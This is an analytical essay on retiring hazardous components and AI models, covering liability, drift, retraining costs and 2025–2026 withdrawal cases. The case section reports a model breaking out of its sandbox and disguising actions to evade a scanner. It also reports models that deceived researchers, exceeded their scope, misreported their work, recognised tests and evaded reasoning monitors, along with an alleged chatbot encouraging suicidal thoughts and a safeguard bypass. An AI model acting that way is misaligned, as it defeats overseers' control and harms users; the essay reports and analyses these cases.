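Operators often object to outside control because they know their systems best. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* treats such knowledge as one of four considerations, along with whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much liability and regulation each cost to administer. A well-informed operator that would pay for all the damage can usually decide for itself. The subsidiaries may know more than a regulator about their controllers, but each would pay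 only a fifth of the cost of a catastrophe, so better knowledge would not lead them to the right decision.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, since regulators lack information and firms can escape part of their liability. For example, a regulator could set a minimum standard and leave operators liable for any harm that still occurs.

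Independent cost estimates can also help, because a company that wants to keep its controller can overstate the cost of replacing it. Claiming $60 million a plant instead of $30 million, for example, doubles the break-even probability to 1 in 1,000. Engineers with no stake in the decision could compare the claim with fixed-price quotations and the bills from completed replacements. They might overlook expenses specific to the plant, such as the costs of a cramped site or a long shutdown, so the operator should have a chance to explain any difference. The refinery consultants' figures suggest that such a study would cost less than 1% of the cost of converting a refinery.

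### Setting money aside

A regulator can also make operators save for a replacement. If a subsidiary pays about $2.4 million a year into a fund that earns 5%, the fund will hold $30 million after ten years. The money would still be available if the subsidiary went bankrupt for some other reason.

The fund would probably also remove the financial reward for delay, but only if the subsidiary can't withdraw the interest. Otherwise, the subsidiary would still earn $1.5 million a year by putting off the replacement. The main objection is that if there is a 90% chance that the controller has no flaw, the fund will probably tie up $30 million for nothing. The rules could allow the money to be released if a reliable test shows that the controller is safe, as long as someone other than the operator judges the result.

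### Phase-out dates and exemptions

A phase-out date gives every competitor the same deadline and gives suppliers time to build enough replacements. But the threat of closure may be no more believable when the date arrives than it was before. An operator that expects an extension has little reason to prepare, and if nobody prepares, the regulator may have to grant one.

Narrow exemptions can reduce this problem. The regulator could exempt one plant at a time, for a fixed period, and only if its customers have no other source of supply. It could also charge for the exemption. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the old controller imposes an expected loss of $2.4 million a year on other people. If the subsidiary pays that amount each year, replacing the controller saves it the full $3 million, so it has the same reason to replace it as society does. The regulator can impose the charge without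 interrupting supply, so the operator is more likely to believe that the regulator will do so.

The regulator has to estimate the failure probability to set the charge, but the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate in this case. If the regulator mistakenly used 1 in 2,000, the charge would be $1.2 million. With the subsidiary's own saving of $600,000, the total would be $1.8 million, still more than the $1.5 million cost of replacement.

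A firm phase-out date can also make the remaining years more dangerous. The water company in the blog post has a reason to neglect the pipes if it expects to lose its contract. The $2 million shutdown system described earlier would save a subsidiary's owners $300,000 a year if it halved a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. With no phase-out date, the subsidiary would buy it, because the savings would continue for decades. If the controller and the shutdown system both had to go in five years, the savings would be worth only $1.3 million to the owners, so the subsidiary wouldn't buy it. Society would still gain about $6.5 million from those five years of protection, so a regulator that sets a phase-out date should also require safeguards until then.

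## What changes when the component is learned?

Most of the calculations so far would also apply if the 20 plants shared a type of valve. A learned controller differs from a valve in two ways that matter for the decision. Its failure probability can rise while nothing inside it changes, and its copies are identical.

### Drift and updates

A model drifts because the world around it changes, not because it wears out as a valve does. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Some models are useful, but when?* from Australia, where New South Wales connected its electricity grid to neighbouring Victoria's in 1997. They trained a model on pre-connection data to forecast demand, then used its forecasts to estimate how demand and price were related. After the connection, the error in that estimate rose almost fivefold, from 0.186 to 0.903.

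Another example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from what people searched for. Google launched it in 2008, updated it once in 2009 and abandoned it in 2015, after it had estimated about twice the true number of cases in the 2012–13 season. Google caused some of the drift by changing its search engine, which it did 86 times in June and July 2012 alone. A chemical company could likewise make its learned controller less reliable by replacing a nearby pump.

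In both examples, people could compare the forecasts with what happened and see the errors growing. But a plant controller may keep the liquid level steady while the chance that it causes a catastrophe rises. Suppose that chance starts at 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant and drift raises it by 20% a year. After about nine years it would pass the break-even figure of 1 in 2,000. Yet there would be about a 95% chance that none of the 20 plants had a catastrophe in the first ten years. Engineers therefore have to watch operating conditions, such as feedstock and temperature, and check whether the training data covered them.

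Retraining can correct drift, but it in effect produces a new component. An update to conventional software can leave much of the record of safe operation intact. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* calculates a program's reliability from its execution paths, the different routes through its code, so engineers need to re-measure only the paths that an update affects. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its behaviour on any input. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns something new and gets worse at cases it used to handle.

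If the company retrained its controller a year ago, only 20 of its 200 plant-years come from the current version. On that record alone, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability rises from 1.5% to about 14% a year. To show that the older record still applies, the engineers could run both versions on ten years of stored sensor readings and investigate every large difference. They could also install the new version at one plant first, which would expose common faults and keep a bad update from reaching all 20 plants at once.

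### One flaw in 20 plants

Suppose each of 20 plants has a 1-in-2,000 chance of failing each year. If the plants fail independently, there is about a 1% chance each year of a $3 billion catastrophe, and two would happen in the same year about once in 21,000 years. If a shared flaw makes all the copies of the component fail together, there is a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $60 billion.

| | Independent failures | All copies fail together |
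|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 0.05% |
| Usual loss when one happens | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| Expected loss | $30 million a year | $30 million a year |
| Chance of ten clean years | 90% | 99.5% |
| Independent years of evidence | 200 | 10 |

The break-even rule uses only the expected loss, so it gives the same answer whether the copies fail separately or together. But when they fail together, the worst loss the company can realistically expect is 20 times larger, and its record contains far less evidence. Identical copies in similar conditions resemble the linked tests that Salako and Zhao studied, so even a much longer clean record might do little to reassure a careful assessor.

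A shared flaw also undermines the proposal to hold the parent company liable. The parent's $12 billion would cover the harm from one catastrophe but only a fifth of the harm from 20. Replacing every controller costs $30 million a year, so the parent's break-even probability for a fleetwide failure is $30 million divided by $12 billion, or 1 in 400, while society's is still 1 in 2,000.

The company also could not rely on the first catastrophe to warn it about the other plants. If all the plants fail together, the highest acceptable chance of a flaw falls from 20.8% to 5.9%, the same as for a single plant.

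Even $60 billion may be too low. After one explosion, the other 19 plants could make up some of the lost output, but if all 20 exploded, none would be left to do so. Even if only a tenth of each plant's failure probability came from conditions that affect all of them, there would still be a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of losing that much.

### What does it cost to replace a model?

Copying a trained model to another plant costs almost nothing, but preparing it for use can be expensive. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of buying and processing data, computing, staff to develop, debug and test the model, connecting it to existing systems, and the disruption when it takes over. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the experts who maintain the model, and notes that installing a new one generally increases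 risk. A chemical plant would also have to pay for safety approval, downtime and staff retraining.

The company pays some of these costs once and others at every plant. Suppose developing and testing a new controller costs $200 million, and installing it costs $20 million a plant. Replacing all 20 controllers still costs $600 million, but the break-even probability now depends on how many plants the company converts.

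| Decision | Cost per plant | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Convert one plant only | $220 million | 1 in 270 |
| Convert all 20 plants | $30 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Convert one more plant once the new controller exists | $20 million | 1 in 3,000 |

An operator with one plant could therefore reasonably keep a controller that an operator with 20 should replace. Small operators can share the development cost by buying from the same supplier, but they would then depend on that supplier and share any flaw in its controller. The company could develop a second design for half its plants for another $200 million, or $10 million a year. If both designs were equally safe, this would reduce the worst case from $60 billion to $30 billion without changing the expected loss, so the second design is worth buying only if the largest losses deserve extra weight.

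Retiring a learned controller may also require training staff in manual control, which is easy to overlook because it appears on no invoice. Staff who join a plant like the one at Yokkaichi after the controller takes over may never learn to set the valves by hand. If the emergency plan depends on manual control, the company has to restore that skill before it can safely switch the controller off. This probably gets harder each year as experienced operators retire, which is a reason not to wait.

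In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) suggests asking whether staff could do the old task competently today without the system. A plant could find out by running one shift a month by hand, at a time when a mistake would do little harm.

### What a withdrawn model leaves behind

Lost skill is one of six kinds of "AI debris", Frimpong's term for effects that continue after an organisation withdraws an AI system. The others are lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, misleading records, routines still built around the system, and unrepaired harm to people. The paper classifies these effects and gives a 13-step checklist for dealing with them, but it contains no measurements. Frimpong leaves a numerical index to future work, so an operator can use the list to identify effects but not to estimate their size.

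One of the paper's two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Frimpong admits that any lasting effect on Amazon's hiring is an inference, because nobody has published evidence of one.

The other case is better documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The harm continued after the authority stopped using the system, but it began while the system was in use, and officials who demanded repayments also caused much of it. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much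 harm a more careful withdrawal would have prevented.

For the company, misleading records may matter most. A new controller trained on ten years of data from plants that the old one ran may learn the same flaw. In the earlier example, where there is a 10% chance of a flaw that causes a catastrophe once a century, a sound replacement saves $3 million a year at each plant. If the new controller has more than a 50% chance of inheriting the flaw, the saving falls below $1.5 million and replacement is no longer worth the money. The company could reduce this risk by training on data from manual operation or from a simulator built independently of the old controller.

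Frimpong doubts that many organisations will complete such a checklist voluntarily, because they would have to document their own failures and name someone responsible. Frimpong therefore recommends that customers or regulators require it, and that the law protect people who report failures honestly.

### When should an operator retrain or switch?

Hoffman and colleagues consider an operator with a fixed budget on a given date. It can keep the model, train it again, or recalibrate it, which means using a small sample of new data to correct its results. They judge each option by its mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors in the final estimate, and look for the one with the highest value of

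−E(MSE) − (*λ*/2)*σ*²(sampling) − (*θ*/2)*σ*²(drift)

The first term is the expected error. The other two penalise uncertainty from random sampling and uncertainty about how far the model has drifted, and *λ* and *θ* set the weight of these penalties. Hoffman and colleagues choose values under which an operator would rarely replace a freshly trained model. In the Australian example, the method recommended recalibrating before the grids joined and retraining afterwards.

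They then estimated a month's electricity costs for an imaginary data centre using the old, recalibrated and retrained models. The total error was $1.26 million with the old model, $837,000 after recalibration and $411,000 after retraining. However, recalibration gave a closer estimate of the whole month's bill, about $454,000 too low, compared with about $635,000 too high after retraining. The method also assumes that a retrained model will be as accurate as the old one was when new, which may not hold if the new conditions are harder to predict.

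An operator usually has to make this choice repeatedly. Regol and colleagues look for the retraining schedule that minimises

*α* × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

where *α* is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. From the accuracy of a few earlier models, they forecast how accurate the current model and future ones will be. Their method retrains when doing so lowers the 95th percentile of the total cost, the level that the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other, which concerned flight delays. It could still be too cautious. On one set of Australian electricity data, with cheap retraining, it retrained 2.5 times on average, while a planner who knew the future would have done so 5.6 times.

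Digalakis and colleagues study a different reason to switch, the arrival of new data, such as readings from a sensor that the old model never used. The new model has few examples to learn from at first, so waiting improves it but leaves less time to use it. If *G*(*t*) is the new model's advantage over the old one per prediction after *t* periods of training data, and the operator plans for *T* periods, the best time to switch is when (*T* − *t*)*G*(*t*) is greatest.

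If the gap between the new model's current and eventual performance shrinks in proportion to *N*^−*a*, where *N* is the number of examples, then the best waiting time for a long horizon *T* grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(1/(1 + *a*)). When *a* is 0.5, for example, a horizon eight times as long justifies waiting only four times as long. In the simplest version, costs determine whether to switch but not when. Digalakis and colleagues tested several rules on 705,302 loans from the lender Lending Club. A rule that projected recent improvement forward did almost as well as perfect foresight, while one that used only current performance sometimes rejected the new model too early.

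### What these methods leave out

All three methods deal with errors common enough to count. To use them for the controller, the company would have to add each version's expected catastrophic loss, *hL*, to its cost in every period. This can change which version it should choose. If a new version saves $500,000 a year in steam but its failure probability is higher by 1 in 2,000, it adds $1.5 million a year in expected losses. The company should reject it, even though it would beat the old version on every ordinary measure.

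The company can't estimate *h* from the usual accuracy tests. Digalakis and colleagues tested the last version of their new model on about 64,000 loans held out of training. If a controller made that many test decisions without a dangerous one, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous decisions would be about 1 in 21,000. At one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, that bound would still allow about 25 dangerous decisions a year. Engineers would have to rely on other evidence, such as how well the interlocks would stop a dangerous decision from causing an explosion.

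A fleetwide catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 would barely affect the 95th percentile that Regol and colleagues use, however large the loss, because it has less than a 5% chance of happening over any period shorter than about a century. An operator should use the average cost instead, and could set a separate limit on the chance of the largest losses. A penalty for variance would at least reflect the shared flaw, because the variance of the company's yearly losses is 20 times greater when all the copies fail together. Hoffman and colleagues use such a penalty, but they apply it to errors in an estimate, so the company would have to apply it to money lost instead. Digalakis and colleagues leave risk limits to future research.

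Updates can cause catastrophes too, which means that frequent retraining is not always safer. Suppose retraining and testing cost $400,000 a plant, and each update has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a catastrophe before engineers find the fault. That adds an expected loss of $600,000, for a total cost *C* of $1 million. Suppose also that drift raises the failure probability by 1 in 30,000 each year until the next retraining, which increases the yearly expected loss by *D* = $100,000 each year. Ignoring discounting, retraining every *n* years costs an average of

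*C*/*n* + *Dn*/2

a year, which is lowest when *n* = √(2*C*/*D*), or about 4.5 years. Without the risk from updates, the answer would be 2.8 years.

### Narrower use, simpler fallbacks and earlier versions

The company could have staff take over during start-up and extreme weather permanently, not just while it investigates the controller. Suppose the controller's failure probability is 1 in 1,000, and those periods make up 5% of the hours but account for 80% of the danger. If trained staff could run the plant safely during them, the company would avoid $2.4 million a year in expected losses and keep most of the steam savings. The remaining expected loss would be $600,000 a year, too little to justify a full replacement. A simple rule based on sensor readings should decide when staff take over, because the controller may not detect unfamiliar conditions.

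Another choice is a simpler fallback that does less. *A formal approach for correct-by-construction system substitution* (2014) allows such a replacement if it still performs the critical functions. At a chemical plant, this could be a rule-based controller that keeps levels and pressures safe but wastes steam. The paper also distinguishes between a substitute that has to start from the beginning and one that can continue from the current state. Starting again might mean shutting the plant down. To continue, the fallback needs accurate readings when it takes over, and engineers have to make sure it won't move the valves suddenly.

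Returning to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy, provided the company has kept the old model and the software needed to run it. The earlier version also has a longer record. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that restoring a backup does not fix problems already present in its weights, so the right remedy depends on where the danger came from.

| Source of the danger | Earlier version | Retrained model | Simpler fallback |
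|---|---|---|---|
| The latest update | Removes the flaw | May remove the flaw | Avoids the flaw |
| Drift | May be even further out of date | Helps if the new data cover the new conditions | Helps if its rules suit the new conditions |
| A flaw present from the start | Has the same flaw | May learn the flaw again | Avoids the flaw if engineers designed it separately |

Engineers should test whichever option they choose, although a learned component may behave differently under test from how it behaves in use.

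If a model's owner traces a flaw to bad training data, the owner can retrain the model from scratch without that data. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model to resemble one trained without that data, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that the owner may have to retrain completely when the security risk is grave. If too little good data remains to train a useful model, they say the owner may consider retiring the existing one.

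## What have operators done with hazardous AI systems?

Since 2025, companies and governments have withdrawn, paused or restricted several AI systems, in most cases because someone thought they were hazardous. None of these decisions followed a catastrophe. All the systems were language models, which a developer can usually switch off for all users at once, so the burden of withdrawal falls mostly on the people who have come to rely on them.

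### GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal took less than 24 hours. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to another model.

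That warmth may also have made the model hazardous. Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that GPT-4o had made their son dependent on it and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. Any product with so many users will have some who later harm themselves, so we can't tell from the number of cases whether GPT-4o raised the risk. But if the plaintiffs are right, users' attachment is a poor measure of the model's value, because the behaviour that made people want to keep it also endangered some of them.

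On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now let people adjust how warm the chatbot sounded. It did not mention the lawsuits or any safety concern.

The 0.1% may understate how many people would miss the model. If it is a share of all ChatGPT users, and one in 20 was a subscriber, then about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o still did. Even so, OpenAI was better prepared for the second removal than for the first, because it had spent the months between them building what users said the substitute lacked.

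OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but still offers it through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, according to its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who use products built on GPT-4o are therefore still exposed to any hazard in the model. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to it from GPT-4o in February had to move again within a month.

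### A model that got out of its sandbox

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff ran it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should have blocked outside access. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The test used a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted its work publicly. In another test, the model disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

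OpenAI paused access to the model. The pause probably caused little disruption, since only some of its own staff were using the model and they could go back to earlier ones. Engineers then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. Checking each action separately had not been enough, because a series of harmless-looking steps could lead to something nobody would have approved. They therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until a person has checked it.

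Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious breach in the several weeks after it restored access.

The replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI gave no counts, and it had designed the safeguards after studying these same incidents, so we can't infer much about how they would handle new kinds of failure. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, and no safeguard intervened. The harm might have been small anyway, as the permissions covered only one part of the system.

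The pause also could not undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries to the benchmark cited it. This leak helped some researchers train a model faster, but stolen passwords or dangerous code would have been just as hard to take back.

### Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

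OpenAI released Astra that month with restricted cyber functions. Most customers could still use the model as they wanted, but security researchers lost some legitimate uses. Withdrawing the whole model would have caused far greater losses, though a restriction protects people only until someone finds a way around it.

By 27 October, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold and costs a tenth as much as Astra for the same amount of text. OpenAI gave Terra the protections it had built for Astra.

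In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

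OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company depended on it, so it gave up future sales without disrupting anyone's work. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model at a fifth of the price. Sol was not a complete substitute if, as Gangwar reports, the cancelled model would have been much better at working without human help.

OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the cancelled version was due. A delay that short is worth accepting to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe, provided that the new version is safer.

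It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safer. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But their reports on their work were more likely to leave out obstacles they had met. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't test the cancelled model.

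GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. This makes its good results less reassuring, since it might behave differently in ordinary use. In some tests, it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than GPT-6 Astra at attacking computers. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of the price, succeeded in 50.5%. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets.

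OpenAI responded by tightening its restrictions, and accepted that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. If the risk of misuse rises in proportion to the success rate in the browser test, the safeguards would have to fail about 41% less often than before to keep the risk the same. That may be hard, because in early tests both new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. Before releasing the models, OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

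### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of a government order. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fable differs mainly in having more safeguards, so its safety depends heavily on them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of these safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order had arrived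 at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details of the security concern.

Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, but they had almost no time to prepare. A developer able to verify who its users are could have kept serving some of them. A verification system is worth building in advance, because an emergency order may leave no time to build one.

Anthropic argued that the suspension prevented little harm. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The break-even rule supports this argument, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere loses little when Fable is suspended. However, the bypass showed that outsiders could get through part of the barrier around a much more capable model, and the government may have worried about what the next bypass would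 reach. Anthropic replied that this first bypass had exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

Anthropic also objected to the precedent. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes its view that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a technique for getting past safeguards) should not force the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic said that if such a jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. This is a good argument against recalling a model for every bypass, but a government could still recall one for a severe bypass.

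Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

A classifier that stops 99% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and if so, the missed cases matter little. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

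### How long did the Pentagon take to replace Claude?

The US defence department's removal of Claude in 2026 followed a dispute over how the military could use the model, not a catastrophic failure. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using it for "all lawful purposes". The case is relevant here only because it shows how long it can take to replace a model that many people and systems depend on.

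Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and allowed six months to move the services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The deadline fell in late August, but the department did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October, more than five weeks later.

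Claude was hard to remove partly because it was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the technology company Palantir operates. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, sources said that staff were still using Claude a week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

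Replacing the software was the easier part of the phase-out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that one model can replace another on a classified network within minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times reported that a contractor expected recertifying systems to take months, that some users were deliberately slow to switch, and that others planned to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. People have less reason to prepare for any phase-out date that they doubt will hold.

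The courts gave them some grounds for doubt. In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in one of its two cases. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's right to exclude Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Ten days later, the department announced that it had stopped using Claude. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

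Early forecasts of the delay were too pessimistic. In March, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported some users' warnings that replacement could take that long. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying the change had had no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the platform and would like customers to believe that its parts are easy to replace. But the Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute, so it had substitutes by then.

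The handover could have taken less than seven months. The department had little safety reason to hurry and was fighting a war, but if it had discovered a dangerous flaw, it could have switched the model off the same day and accepted the disruption. If it had instead kept a flawed model running for seven months, the expected loss would have been about $18 million, using the earlier example's figures of a 1-in-100 yearly failure probability and a $3 billion loss. An operator can reduce that loss by testing a substitute before it needs one.

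### How much can these cases show?

Most of the systems had short operating records. GPT-4o had been public for about 21 months when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT, but Fable had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it. The long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra had never been public. A few days of use by a very large number of people can reveal common failures, but it gives attackers little time to find a bypass and do serious harm with it. None of these systems had a record as long as that of a plant controller that has run for ten years.

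The companies also chose what to disclose. OpenAI described a few incidents with its long-horizon model without saying how many there had been, and much of what outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from news reports. A developer that found a hazard and quietly kept its model running would not appear among these cases, so the cases probably make the industry look more cautious than it is.

The stated reasons may not have been the only ones. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's retirement to low use, but the lawsuits gave it another motive, and running fewer models also saves money. The defence department cited national security, but the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut,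 so competition may also have influenced the timing.

Given those limits, the decisions seem to have followed the cost of withdrawal at least as closely as the size of the hazard. OpenAI cancelled a model that no customer was using and paused one that only its staff used, but it restored GPT-4o within a day when subscribers objected. This is partly what the break-even rule recommends. But OpenAI's announcements about GPT-4o and the long-horizon model contain no estimate of the likelihood of serious harm or the cost of withdrawal, so readers can't check whether OpenAI weighed one against the other.

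### What do the rules require?

Article 20 of the EU AI Act will apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to keep a water supply safe. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Article 20 doesn't always require withdrawal, and it doesn't require a retirement plan.

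Most of the models in this section are general-purpose models, which have separate rules under the Act, so Article 20 would not cover them directly. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations have working procedures, and people responsible for them, to replace or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use (Manage 2.4). NIST also advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, but leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate.

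Australia's technical standard for AI in government covers how an agency should retire a system once it has decided to. Statement 40 calls for a decommissioning plan, statement 41 covers shutting the system down, and statement 42 covers the final records and reports. OpenAI handled this practical work badly when it first removed GPT-4o.

| Provision | Does it require a plan? | Does it require withdrawal? | What triggers action? |
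|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | No | Sometimes, as one of several remedies | Reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules |
| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Recommends procedures and named responsibilities | No, but recommends being able to deactivate | Results inconsistent with intended use |
| Australia, statements 40 to 42 | Yes, for agencies that follow the standard | No, they explain how to shut down | The agency's own decision |

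None of the three gives a failure probability or a size of loss at which an operator must retire a system. The company with the 20 plants could have a controller with a failure probability of 1 in 500, four times the break-even figure, and a clean record, so nobody would have an obvious reason to act. European regulators might still object under the Act's general requirement that any remaining risk be acceptable, but they would have to decide what "acceptable" means.

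OpenAI's Critical level is a more definite threshold than any of these, although it measures what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. When a model reaches it, OpenAI must add safeguards, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. Reaching the level does not by itself require OpenAI to withdraw a model already in use.

After the Fable suspension, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could have helped the government and Anthropic discuss the Amazon report in the same terms. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks, but its outline does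 not include a score at which a developer should withdraw the model.
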